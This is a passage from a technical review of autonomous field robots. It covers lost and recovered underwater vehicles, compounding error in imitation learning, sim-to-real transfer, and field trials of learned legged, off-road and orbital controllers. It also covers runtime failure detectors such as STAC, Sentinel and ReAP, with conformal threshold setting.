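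Ran's team built up each survey in stages, starting near the seabed and outside the ice, and approached the underside of the ice only after gathering information about the cavity. This reduces the risk of hitting unknown terrain but does little to protect the vehicle if a component fails 15 kilometres into the cavity. Wåhlin had accepted the risk of losing the vehicle, and called such a loss "a likely end for Ran".

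The university has ordered a replacement from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg, with delivery due in the winter of 2026/2027. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* reports that Ran II will have more robust decision support for emergencies and improved navigation. Neither statement from the university identifies a cause of the loss, and the upgrades don't indicate one because they would make sense whatever happened.

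### Vehicles that came back

An AUV that misses its meeting point may still return. *Feb 10* (Ling, 2022), a blog post from an Antarctic cruise, describes how the British AUV Boaty McBoatface failed to come back on time from a run that took it 20 kilometres in under the Dotson Ice Shelf. The team tried 21 times over 10 hours to contact it by sound, without success. A day later the vehicle reached the time limit at which it was supposed to abandon the mission and surface, but a three-hour search found nothing. Late the following evening it began sending satellite messages, and the ship picked it up. The post doesn't explain the delay.

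Nupiri muka's campaigns show how a team can extend a vehicle's range in steps. At the Sørsdal Glacier in 2019, it went 200 metres under the ice shelf, then 500, then 700. At Thwaites Glacier in 2020, it made six missions under sea ice, starting with 1 kilometre and reaching 30, for a total of nearly 80 kilometres. Sea ice kept it from reaching the ice shelf, so the 30-kilometre mission is weaker evidence about operating under ice shelves than its length suggests.

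Some runs in 2025 and 2026 were much shorter. Mackenzie (2025), in *AWI Completes First Under-Ice Dive in the Arctic with an ecoSUB AUV*, reports that Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute (AWI) sent a small AUV under Arctic sea ice for several minutes and recovered it safely, but gives no distance.

The Japanese AUV MONACA was nearly lost near Antarctica's Totten Glacier on 15 March 2026, during a run of only four 500-metre legs. Cowing (2026), in *Ocean Planet Exploration*, reproduces the account by Japan's National Institute of Polar Research. The team had tested the vehicle on a cable that morning and tracked it by sound from the icebreaker Shirase during the run. MONACA completed its programme and came up on schedule, but wind and currents had pushed it and a field of sea ice together, and it surfaced under the ice.

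The team sent an acoustic command to dive, move and surface again. MONACA received it after several attempts but came up under ice again, with perhaps one or two hours of battery power left. Shirase broke the ice around the expected position without finding the vehicle. A search of about 14 hours over three days also failed, and the crew called it off on 19 March. The next night a satellite beacon with its own power supply transmitted MONACA's position, and on 21 March the crew recovered the vehicle undamaged.

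The beacon's separate battery saved MONACA because sea ice drifts and opens. Under an ice shelf, the beacon would have had no view of the sky, however long its battery lasted. The vehicle had followed its program correctly, but the assumption that a patch of water clear at the start would still be clear half an hour later was wrong.

In summer 2026, a project led by the British Antarctic Survey set out to operate several AUVs at once near the fronts of Greenland's glaciers. Marine Technology News' *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (2026) describes the main safeguard, acoustic tracking from both the research ship and a smaller boat. That article and Tatalović's *A robot swarm is on a mission to map Greenland's perilous ice sheets* (2026) both date from July, so they describe plans rather than results.

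### A loss in the deep sea

Pressure also threatens vehicles in deep water. On 5 March 2010, researchers lost the Autonomous Benthic Explorer (ABE) off Chile on its 222nd dive. Stanway (2010) writes in *Requiem Explorator* that acoustic contact ended after ABE had descended normally to 3 kilometres and dropped its descent weight.

ABE had several ways to return to the surface from open water. Two transponders, each with its own battery in its own glass sphere, could receive a command to drop the weights. If the vehicle got stuck, a timer would make it back out, which had worked several times before. Another timer, also with its own battery, would release the weights about an hour after the planned end of the mission. The team sent abort commands to both transponders, waited for the timers and listened for the radio beacon, but heard nothing.

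The team's best explanation was that one of the glass spheres had imploded. An implosion releases energy roughly equal to the water pressure times the sphere's volume. At 3,000 metres, where the pressure is about 30 million pascals, a 17-inch sphere enclosing about 0.035 cubic metres would release about a million joules. ABE carried six spheres of that size and four smaller ones, and one implosion would probably have destroyed the rest. The safety systems had separate batteries and received signals on different frequencies, but they all depended on glass under the same pressure.

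No one heard an implosion, though, and the crew should have been able to hear and feel one through the ship's hull. There is better evidence that Nereus, a deep-diving vehicle lost in 2014, imploded. According to a timeline from UNOLS, contact ended suddenly as the vehicle lifted off the seabed. At about that time, a team member below decks heard two loud, echoing sounds, then many smaller ones like popping corn, though nobody logged them until later. Less than 13 hours after contact ended, the crew found pieces of Nereus floating. People had been piloting the vehicle, so its loss is weak evidence about autonomous control, but it supports the view that pressure can destroy a vehicle before any fault response can begin.

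## Learned controllers outside their training data

The landers, rovers and underwater vehicles described so far ran mostly on rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, so how it copes with an unfamiliar environment depends on what the training contained. Engineers usually train such controllers by imitation or by trial and error in a simulator, and the two methods fail in different ways.

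In imitation learning, an expert performs the task while a computer records what the expert observed and did at each moment. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to these records. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) writes it as a minimisation:

π̂ = arg min E[ℓ(s, π, π*)], averaged over the states s that the expert visits

Here π* is the expert's policy and ℓ measures how much the learner's action in state s differs from the expert's. States that the expert never visits don't enter the average, so training doesn't determine what the learner does there.

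In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. This takes millions of attempts, many of which end in a fall, so engineers normally train in simulation. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a 15-kilogram four-legged robot on 4,096 simulated copies at once. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics card. A policy trained this way has practised recovering from its own mistakes, but only in simulation.

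### Why small errors compound

Suppose an expert drives a rover along a track and always stays near the middle. A policy trained to imitate these drives makes a small steering error, and the rover ends up half a metre to the left. None of the demonstrations covers that position, so the policy's next action is more likely to be wrong, and a second mistake takes the rover somewhere even less familiar.

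Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost. Let the task have H steps, each of which costs 1 if it goes wrong, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in a state the expert would visit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result, up to a constant factor, as

extra cost ≤ min{H, εH²}

A longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. If a task has H steps, the policy has probability ε of making its first mistake at each step it reaches without one, and it never recovers, then the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils H − t + 1 steps, including step t.

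Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon developed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs the learned policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state it reached, and engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proves that this eventually produces a policy with a low error rate in the states it visits, provided that the type of policy in use can achieve such a rate on any mix of states. The policy's performance then falls short of the expert's by an amount that grows only in proportion to the length of the task, roughly μεH, where ε is the error rate, H is the length of the task and μ is the most that one mistake can worsen performance if the expert takes over right after it.

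The controller in PROOF chooses an action 50 times a second, so 100 steps take 2 seconds and 1,000 steps take 20. With an illustrative error rate of one in a thousand, and mistakes that the expert could put right at a cost of 5 steps, the formulas give:

| Extra cost, in steps | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, bound εH² | 10 | 1,000 |
| Behaviour cloning, expected cost if the policy never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |
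| DAgger, μεH with μ = 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

When a task becomes ten times longer, the expected cost rises about 75-fold for behaviour cloning but only tenfold for DAgger.

The linear bound holds only if mistakes can be undone. A rover can steer back after drifting half a metre, but it cannot finish the task after driving off a ledge. In the second case, μ is close to H and the bound again grows with the square of H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in general, even if it can query the expert while the robot is running.

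Errors can grow faster still when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error compounds exponentially. One of its proofs uses a growth factor of 1.05 per step, up to a limit, which would multiply an error by about 120 over 100 steps. These problems are worst cases designed for a proof, so they don't show how fast errors grow on a typical robot.

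Many current robot models make fewer decisions by producing a block of actions at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes compounding error as a common argument for doing so. If a block of ten actions were no more likely to contain a mistake than a single action, a task of 1,000 steps would need only 100 decisions, and the expected loss in the table would fall from 368 steps to about 49. However, the robot does not react to anything new until it finishes the block.

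Labelling thousands of states by hand is slow, but in simulation the expert can be a program. Wang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact height of the simulated terrain, information no real robot has. The teacher then labelled the states reached by a "student" policy that had only depth images from a camera. The robot runs the student policy.

### From the simulator to the real robot

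A policy can do well in simulation but badly on the real robot, a problem called the simulation-to-reality gap, because the simulator models the robot, its sensors or the ground inaccurately. Wang and colleagues' robot has a stated maximum joint torque of 45 newton-metres, but using that value in simulation led to a large gap when the robot jumped and climbed. Lowering the simulated limit to 30 newton-metres substantially improved transfer to the real robot.

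The standard remedy is domain randomisation. Instead of one simulator, engineers use many, each with different settings ξ drawn from chosen ranges, and train the policy for the highest average reward R:

θ* = arg max E[R(θ, ξ)], averaged over ξ

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the policy's neural network. The hope is that the real world will resemble some point within the ranges. PROOF used these, among others:

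| Property | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Friction under the feet | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Mass of the body | 0.5 kg lighter to 1 kg heavier |
| Centre of mass | up to 5 cm off along each axis |
| Stiffness and damping of the actuators | 80 to 120% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
| Pushes | every 10 seconds, up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction |

The torque limit is not among the randomised properties, so the researchers had to correct it by hand.

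No single way of walking is ideal on both slippery and grippy ground, so many policies also receive recent sensor history. PROOF's controller gets the last ten sets of joint positions, joint speeds, body rotation rates and its own commands, which cover a fifth of a second. The network can then respond when the legs haven't moved as the commands should have made them move. It can also use the history to estimate the body's speed, which no sensor on the robot measures.

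Training on a wide range of conditions helps only if the policy can learn from it. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, trained policies to fly a small robot to a target position. One policy, trained on widely varied targets from the start, reached about 10% of them in simulation. Another started with a single easy target, progressed through 22 levels of increasing variation, and reached 92%. This second policy was trained with the robot's mass within 1.5 kilograms of the normal 9.1, yet it still reached 89% of targets when the mass varied by up to 100%. A policy can therefore tolerate values well outside its training range, at least in a simulator that is otherwise the same.

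Randomising a simulation can't add physics that the simulator leaves out. Schiaparelli's randomised landing simulations all shared one incomplete model of the parachute. PROOF's nine training terrains include slopes, stairs, gaps and beams but no soft ground, and varying the friction of a hard surface does not train a policy to walk on a crust that breaks under its feet.

Sensor history has a different weakness, since it reveals a change in the ground only after the robot has touched it. That is early enough to correct a stumble but too late at the edge of a gap. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the camera images in simulation, they left out gaps and beams because a robot can't cross them without seeing them. On slopes, stairs and rough ground, a controller whose teacher had never practised without terrain data failed in all 500 trials. A controller whose teacher had done so succeeded in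 73 to 96% of trials, depending on the terrain, and adding a monitor that blocks bad images raised this to between 95 and 100%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising without vision. The corruptions were stronger forms of ones used in training, and the researchers acknowledge that no such set can cover every sensor fault. On the real robot, strong motion blur on stairs cut success to three trials in five at 0.5 metres per second and two in five at 1 metre per second.

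### Legged robots on natural terrain

Learned walking has become good enough for hikes of several kilometres. Miki, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild*, sent a four-legged ANYmal robot along two trails in the Swiss Alps. Every 10 seconds, a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text from the internet) lists what the cameras show and gives each item a risk between 0 and 1. A segmentation network then works out which pixels belong to which item and calculates the risk at each pixel:

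risk = Σ v · p, summed over the items

A pixel's risk is the sum of p × v over the items it might belong to, where v is an item's risk and p is the probability that the pixel belongs to it. If a path has a risk of 0.1 and a lake 1.0, a pixel that is 70% likely to be path and 30% likely to be lake gets 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.37. Two policies trained in simulation use the resulting map, one to choose a direction and the other to place the feet. A person picks rough waypoints beforehand, and a route server connects them along known hiking paths.

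| Hike | Distance | Interventions | Interventions per km | Time under autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zermatt | 10.1 km | 2 | 0.20 | 96.7% |
| Seealpsee | 2.38 km | 3 | 1.26 | 97.5% |

The robot needed six times as many interventions per kilometre at Seealpsee as at Zermatt, but they took up a slightly smaller share of the time because the Zermatt interventions took longer. The robot walked each trail only once, in daylight and mostly good visibility.

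Four of the five interventions resulted from errors by the segmentation network. Miki and colleagues blame none of the five mainly on the walking policy, and none on the vision-language model. At Zermatt, the vision-language model correctly identified a fence, but the segmentation network failed to locate it in the image, and the robot walked into it. Later the network failed to distinguish a newly made path from the rocks around it, and the robot headed for a cliff until the operator took over. At Seealpsee, the network missed the shallow edge of the lake and lost an unclear path on a slippery slope. In the fifth intervention, people carried the robot over a turnstile because it was too big to pass through. The vision-language model was an early version of GPT-4 with image input. Today's models are far better, but a better one might not have prevented any of these interventions.

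Two other results from 2026 show learned walking over shorter distances. In *SOLO*, a humanoid walked 1.5 kilometres over stairs, slopes, grass and uneven ground without a reset or physical help. An operator steered it by joystick throughout, so the run tested its walking but not its choice of route. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* describes a robot with wheels on its legs that autonomously covered about 2.8 kilometres of pavements, park and stairs. The main practical problem was heat, because rolling on wheels concentrated the load on the hip joints.

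### Learned driving off-road

Off-road vehicles often use a learned model to judge which ground they can cross and a conventional planner to steer. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models on a wheeled Husky robot in forest and on gravel. All four drove the same route of about 1.1 kilometres on the same day with the same planner, and they differed only in the labels used to train them. One model learned from images labelled by people. The other three learned from recorded drives, on the assumption that a vehicle can cross ground it has already crossed. One of these three counted only the strip under the wheels as drivable. The other two extended the label to the surrounding surface, one using the outlines of objects and the other using clusters of similar-looking pixels.

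| Source of the labels | Offline score | Interventions | Interventions per km | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives, extended by object outlines | 0.956 | 3 | 2.7 | 99.0% |
| Recorded drives, extended by similar pixels | 0.948 | 3 | 2.8 | 97.7% |
| People | 0.985 | 7 | 6.3 | 96.3% |
| Recorded drives, strip under the wheels only | 0.639 | 8 | 6.9 | 87.5% |

The offline score is the probability that a model rates a random drivable patch above a random undrivable one in a separate set of images. The model with the best score needed more than twice as many interventions as the two just below it, so the offline score did not identify the best model in the field. However, there were few interventions, and if two models were equally good, ten interventions would still split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time.

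Bonilla and colleagues credit the result partly to labels that the robot collected itself, but the recorded drives came from a public dataset made with a different, all-terrain vehicle. This weakens their explanation, though it makes the transfer more impressive. They also warn that if a heavy vehicle can flatten a bush, its drives will label bushes as drivable, and a smaller robot trained on those labels may get stuck.

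Over all four runs, the operator intervened 21 times in 4.47 kilometres and just under two hours, or about 4.7 times per kilometre and 11 times per hour. These figures can't be compared directly with those from other projects, because Bonilla and colleagues count every time the operator switched off autonomous control, including brief help at a sharp turn. *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Schmittle, 2025) describes a narrower rule used in RACER, a US military research programme in which full-size vehicles drive tens of kilometres without prior maps. RACER counts an intervention only when a person or a low-level safety system has to stop behaviour that endangers the vehicle.

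*Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 5.5 kilometres of continuous autonomous driving at an average of 27 kilometres per hour, or about 12 minutes of driving. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained a model on satellite images, aerial laser scans and 1,130 kilometres of human driving to map drivable ground before the robot sets off. On seven routes at two sites, the map cut interventions by about 85% compared with a planner that used only the robot's own sensors. The overhead data evidently showed much of the terrain that was unfamiliar to the robot. Such data helps on Earth and, to a lesser extent, on Mars, but not under an ice shelf.

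### Learned control in orbit

Researchers first tested learned controllers on free-flying robots and satellites in space in 2025. On 27 May, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves around the International Space Station with electric fans. The controller was the policy that Stewart and colleagues had trained through 22 levels. In about seven minutes, it attempted eight manoeuvres, and seven succeeded (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*). When leaving its dock, the robot stopped short of its half-metre target but within the permitted error of 10 centimetres.

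The first attempt to redock failed. The position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the robot's software switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A second attempt under learned control succeeded. The team couldn't determine the cause of the failure from the data but suspects that the robot's position estimate was wrong. If so, the learned controller may have responded correctly to bad information, as Schiaparelli's thruster logic did. The flight showed that learned control can work in orbit, but not that it is better than the standard controller, which finished its manoeuvres more accurately in simulation.

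On 30 October 2025, a learned controller turned a satellite for the first time. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller, which was trained entirely in simulation for InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that rotates by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. The training varied the simulated satellite's resistance to rotation about each axis by up to 15%. In orbit, the controller brought the satellite within 1 degree of its target on all axes in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The satellite measured its orientation only by adding up gyroscope readings, so these figures don't account for gyroscope drift.

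The flight also included an unplanned change from training. In simulation, the wheels could change speed by 336 revolutions per minute each second, but the operators had since tightened the safety limits, so on the first flight they could change by only 50, about a seventh as much. The controller coped, but the researchers still retrained it with the new limits before the later tests.

Neither controller has to touch anything except a dock, and engineers can model the rotation of a rigid body in free fall much more accurately than a walking robot's foot on gravel. Success in orbit therefore gives little reason to expect similar success on a planet's surface.

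### General-purpose robot models under changed conditions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. It is meant to do many jobs, whereas most of the controllers above do only one. Such models often succeed in over 90% of trials on standard tests, where the scene looks much like it did in training.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this depends on familiar conditions by changing one thing at a time in a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It covered ten models, several of them variants of one design, OpenVLA. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) later ran a newer model, w²VLA, on the same benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent. The averages are plain means of the ten models' results, and a dash marks a figure that is not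 available here.

| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 88.6 |
| Camera position or angle | 28 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31 | 37.2 | 6.6 | – |
| Noise or blur in the images | 51 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 88.1 |
| Layout of the objects | 61 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Lighting | 61 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
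| Wording of the instruction | 65 | 81.5 | 61.0 | – |
| Background | 68 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 87.5 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance the most by far. Both change the relation between what the camera shows and how the arm has to move. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) argues that the models overfit to the camera viewpoints in their training data because their inputs are flat images with no information about where the camera is. A camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the hand. OpenVLA-OFT has one, and a version without it fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

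The models tolerated reworded instructions partly because they had learned to associate a scene with a movement and made little use of the wording. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When the researchers changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. Several models also ignored extra objects on the table but failed much more often when someone moved the target, which suggests that they had memorised where it usually stood.

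None of these tests involved a field robot, and a simulated kitchen table differs greatly from a site such as a glacier. But outdoors, knocks commonly shift a robot's camera on its mount, and people at a remote site may be unable to straighten it.

### Whether broader training is closing the gap

There is good evidence that broader training helps. Miki and colleagues' robot crossed alpine terrain without training on images of those trails, because its vision-language model had learned about paths, lakes and fences from the internet. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a model trained on a real robot arm with five camera placements also worked with cameras in new places and with moving and hand-held ones, a large improvement on models that fail when the camera moves. Its remaining failures came mainly from objects at the edge of the image, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the arm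 blocking the camera's view.

Fei and colleagues also conclude that varied training data makes models more robust, and cite π0 and its variant π0-fast as examples. Their results only partly support this. Of the ten models, π0-fast lost the least performance when the camera, image noise or layout changed, but π0 lost the most when the starting pose changed, dropping by 87.6 percentage points.

Training seems to close the gap mainly for the kinds of variation it includes. The 2026 model w²VLA lost 1.6 points when the lighting changed but 78.8 when the camera changed, so its robustness to one did not predict its robustness to the other. *RobustRLlib* found much the same when it tested policies against different kinds of disturbance. Researchers who know that cameras move can train for it, as the work with five camera placements shows, but they can't train for a condition that nobody has thought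 of. The qualification problem therefore applies to training data as well as to written rules.

More images also won't help where the danger isn't visible. Miki and colleagues say that their system can't reliably tell thin ice, deep mud or loose gravel from safer ground by sight, because the difference shows mainly on contact. Perseverance had the same problem at Summerland Trail, where the slope looked like others it had climbed.

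The claim that some unfamiliar cases will always remain is therefore almost certainly true, but the field tests are too short to show how often such cases occur. The legged and off-road runs whose distances appear above total about 27 kilometres. If a robot met a certain hazard once every 100 kilometres on average, there would be only about a one-in-four chance of it occurring during those runs.

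## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and failures during operation

Training can't cover every condition, so a field robot needs to detect unfamiliar conditions and failures while it is working. A runtime monitor does this by calculating a number from the robot's data and raising an alarm when the number crosses a limit. On rovers and AUVs, engineers usually choose what to calculate and set the limit by hand. For learned controllers, researchers often calculate the number with a neural network and set the limit from records of successful runs.

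### Limits that engineers set by hand

The simplest check compares one reading with a fixed limit. A rover stops if its body tilts too far, or if a wheel motor draws too much current, which often means that something is blocking the wheel. Other checks compare the motion that the software predicted with the motion that the sensors measured:

r = |measured motion − predicted motion|, with an alarm if r > T

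To enforce its slip limit, Perseverance compares the movement predicted from wheel travel with the movement measured by visual odometry. A similar check, a limit on position error, returned the space station robot Astrobee to its standard controller.

Checks that compare a measured quantity with a limit need no training data and run on slow computers. When one raises an alarm, people know which quantity crossed which limit. These checks can also catch conditions that nobody foresaw. For example, a limit on slip responds to loose ground regardless of what made it loose.

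Comparing predictions with sensor readings is only as reliable as the readings themselves. An autonomous underwater vehicle that measures only its speed through the water can drift in a current for hours while its predicted and measured motion agree. When a prediction and a reading disagree, the software may reject the correct one, as HAKUTO-R Mission 1's software did when it rejected a true altitude reading. Some alarms also come late. For example, a rover can't measure slip on a patch of sand until its wheels are on it.

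The largest gap is in detecting failures that don't push any measurement past its limit. A robot arm can put a cup down beside the plate instead of on it, or stop halfway through a task, while every joint angle and motor current stays normal. Engineers can write checks for such mistakes, but only for the ones they anticipate.

### From a score to an alarm

A learned detector replaces the hand-picked quantity with a score. Some scores measure how unlike the training data an input is. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called FIPER, which gets such a score from a technique called random network distillation:

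1. The policy converts each observation into a list of numbers, e, called an embedding.
2. A network f, whose weights are random and never change, converts e into another list of numbers.
3. Before deployment, engineers train a second network, g, to reproduce the output of f on familiar data.
4. During operation, the score is the difference between the two outputs, s(e) = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖².

The second network was trained to copy the first only on familiar inputs, so their outputs differ little on those inputs and tend to differ more on unfamiliar ones. Policies can often handle a brief or mild surprise, so FIPER combines these difference scores over a sliding window of recent steps. It also calculates a second score for how uncertain the policy's proposed actions are.

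Other scores measure whether a policy keeps changing its plan. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes one called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency). Many policies plan a block of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out 8 of them, the last 8 actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. STAC compares these overlapping parts and adds up the differences:

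η = Σ D(old plan, new plan), summed over all replanning steps so far

Comparing a single pair of plans would be misleading, because a policy may choose at random between two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. STAC therefore samples many plans each time, and D measures the statistical distance between one set and the next. The sum of these distances, η, can reveal a slight jitter that continues throughout the run. The detector raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold γ.

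### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A low threshold causes many false alarms, while a high one misses failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing the threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level α. Engineers record n successful runs, note the highest score in each, and sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest, where

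k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 runs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th lowest score, or the second highest.

If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes that run from the other 50, so its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

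This figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the engineers might have recorded. There is about a 28% chance that their particular set makes the threshold too low, so that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. A 5% rate needs at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer, k is larger than n and no recorded score is high enough to serve as the threshold. A 1% rate needs at least 99, which is a lot for a robot that carries out a few expensive missions a year.

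It matters that the rule uses the highest score of a whole run. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared thresholds that cover the whole run with thresholds set separately for each moment. The separate thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones, because a good run has many chances to cross them. If each of 100 moments had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of good runs would raise at least one. (Real scores change gradually, so the true share would be lower.)

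Agia states the guarantee only for new runs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded calibration runs, so it does not hold in the unfamiliar conditions that the detector is supposed to identify. If engineers record 50 drives on firm ground and the rover then reaches sand, even a successful drive may score higher than all 50, and the false-alarm rate could approach 100%.

Recording more runs at one site helps less than one might expect. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers usually train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in varied weather, but a vehicle probably meets only one kind of weather on any one trip. Fifty drives in the same week therefore provide many samples of the robot's behaviour in only a few weather conditions.

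The rule also doesn't guarantee that failures will be detected. A detector that ignored the robot and assigned each run a random score would still satisfy it. With 50 calibration runs, that detector would raise an alarm on 3.9% of successful runs and 3.9% of failed ones. Agia notes that a guarantee on detection would also need data from failed runs. Engineers can collect that data for known kinds of failure, but not for kinds that have never occurred.

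### Unfamiliar conditions and failing tasks

A novelty score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to when a robot should stop, because the robot may succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole robot. In their example, a delivery drone's vision software fails to recognise an unfamiliar breed of bird far away and a tree close by. Both errors are of the same kind, but only the missed tree is likely to cause a collision. Speed also matters, since a fast drone may have no time to recover from one missed detection.

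One of Agia's experiments shows that novelty can be a poor predictor of failure. In a simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three novelty detectors measured how far the image embeddings were from those in successful calibration runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, all three flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded, so their alarms did not help predict which runs would fail. STAC flagged 99% of the failures and only 7% of the successes. With familiar boxes, one of the three novelty detectors caught only 25% of the failures.

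Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, measure the robot's performance instead of its inputs. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. Their training method produces a policy along with an upper limit C̄ on its average cost in environments like the training ones, and this limit holds with 99% probability. If the average cost c over n new runs is above C̄, the probability of a result at least that bad without a harmful shift is at most

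p ≤ exp(−2n(c − C̄)²)

The researchers trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs, assigning a cost of 1 to a failed grasp and 0 to a successful one, and obtained a C̄ of 0.1. They then gave it bowls. If the arm failed to lift the first two, p would be at most exp(−2 × 2 × 0.9²), or about 0.04, which is below the usual 5% level. In the actual experiments, the detector needed three bowls with a real arm and four in simulation.

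The same researchers also tested a simulated drone on obstacle courses that looked different from those in training but were no harder for it. Two standard novelty detectors classified 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as out-of-distribution, compared with 0.1% for the task-driven detector. They then flew a real drone in wind of up to about 5 metres per second, created by a fan. The policy received only a depth image, which does not show wind, so no detector that relied on the policy's output alone could have found the change. The task-driven detector found it at the highest fan setting, because the drone flew closer to the obstacles. Perseverance's slip limit had the same advantage at Summerland Trail, because it measured the rover's motion.

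The drawback is that performance has to get worse before the detector can respond. The drone's performance score depends on its distance from obstacles, so the detector can respond to near misses as well as crashes. But even ten flights through a course with narrower gaps were too few to reach the 95% confidence level. A test that needs several runs can't help a lander, which makes only one descent.

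### Sentinel: one detector for erratic behaviour, another for lack of progress

STAC can also miss failures when a policy is consistently wrong. A robot that puts an object in the wrong place, or stands still, can still produce plans that agree with each other. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, therefore runs a second detector alongside STAC. At intervals, it sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and the model assesses whether the robot is making enough progress.

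Sentinel uses its fast detector for erratic movement, which can knock things over within seconds. A lack of progress is less urgent, so Sentinel leaves it to a vision-language model, which was GPT-4o in most of the tests and took 14 seconds on average to answer. The model needed the video. When it received only a single image in the box-closing task, it flagged every successful run as a failure. Current models are much more capable, so the results for the vision-language half of Sentinel are probably out of date.

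In simulated runs where the policy mostly failed by not making progress, STAC alone detected 44% of failures. Both detectors together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table, in ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
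| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Detecting ten out of ten failures is encouraging, but a detector that catches only 74% of failures would still catch ten in a row about one time in twenty. The threshold came from ten successful runs, which can guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1/11, or 9%, at best. Agia also says Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

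### ReAP: predicting the result of an action

A warning is more useful if it comes before the robot acts. ReAP, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates the risk of each action the policy proposes before the robot carries it out. Its first part is a detector that compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers, z, and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues trained the detector on successful and failed runs. The target risk was 0 throughout a successful run and rose steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody had to mark when a run started to go wrong.

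The second part predicts how the next H actions will change z:

ẑ(t + H) = z(t) + Δ(z(t), a(t), …, a(t + H − 1))

Here Δ is a neural network and a(t) is the action at step t. The detector's final stage then converts the predicted ẑ into a risk, as it does for the present. ReAP raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

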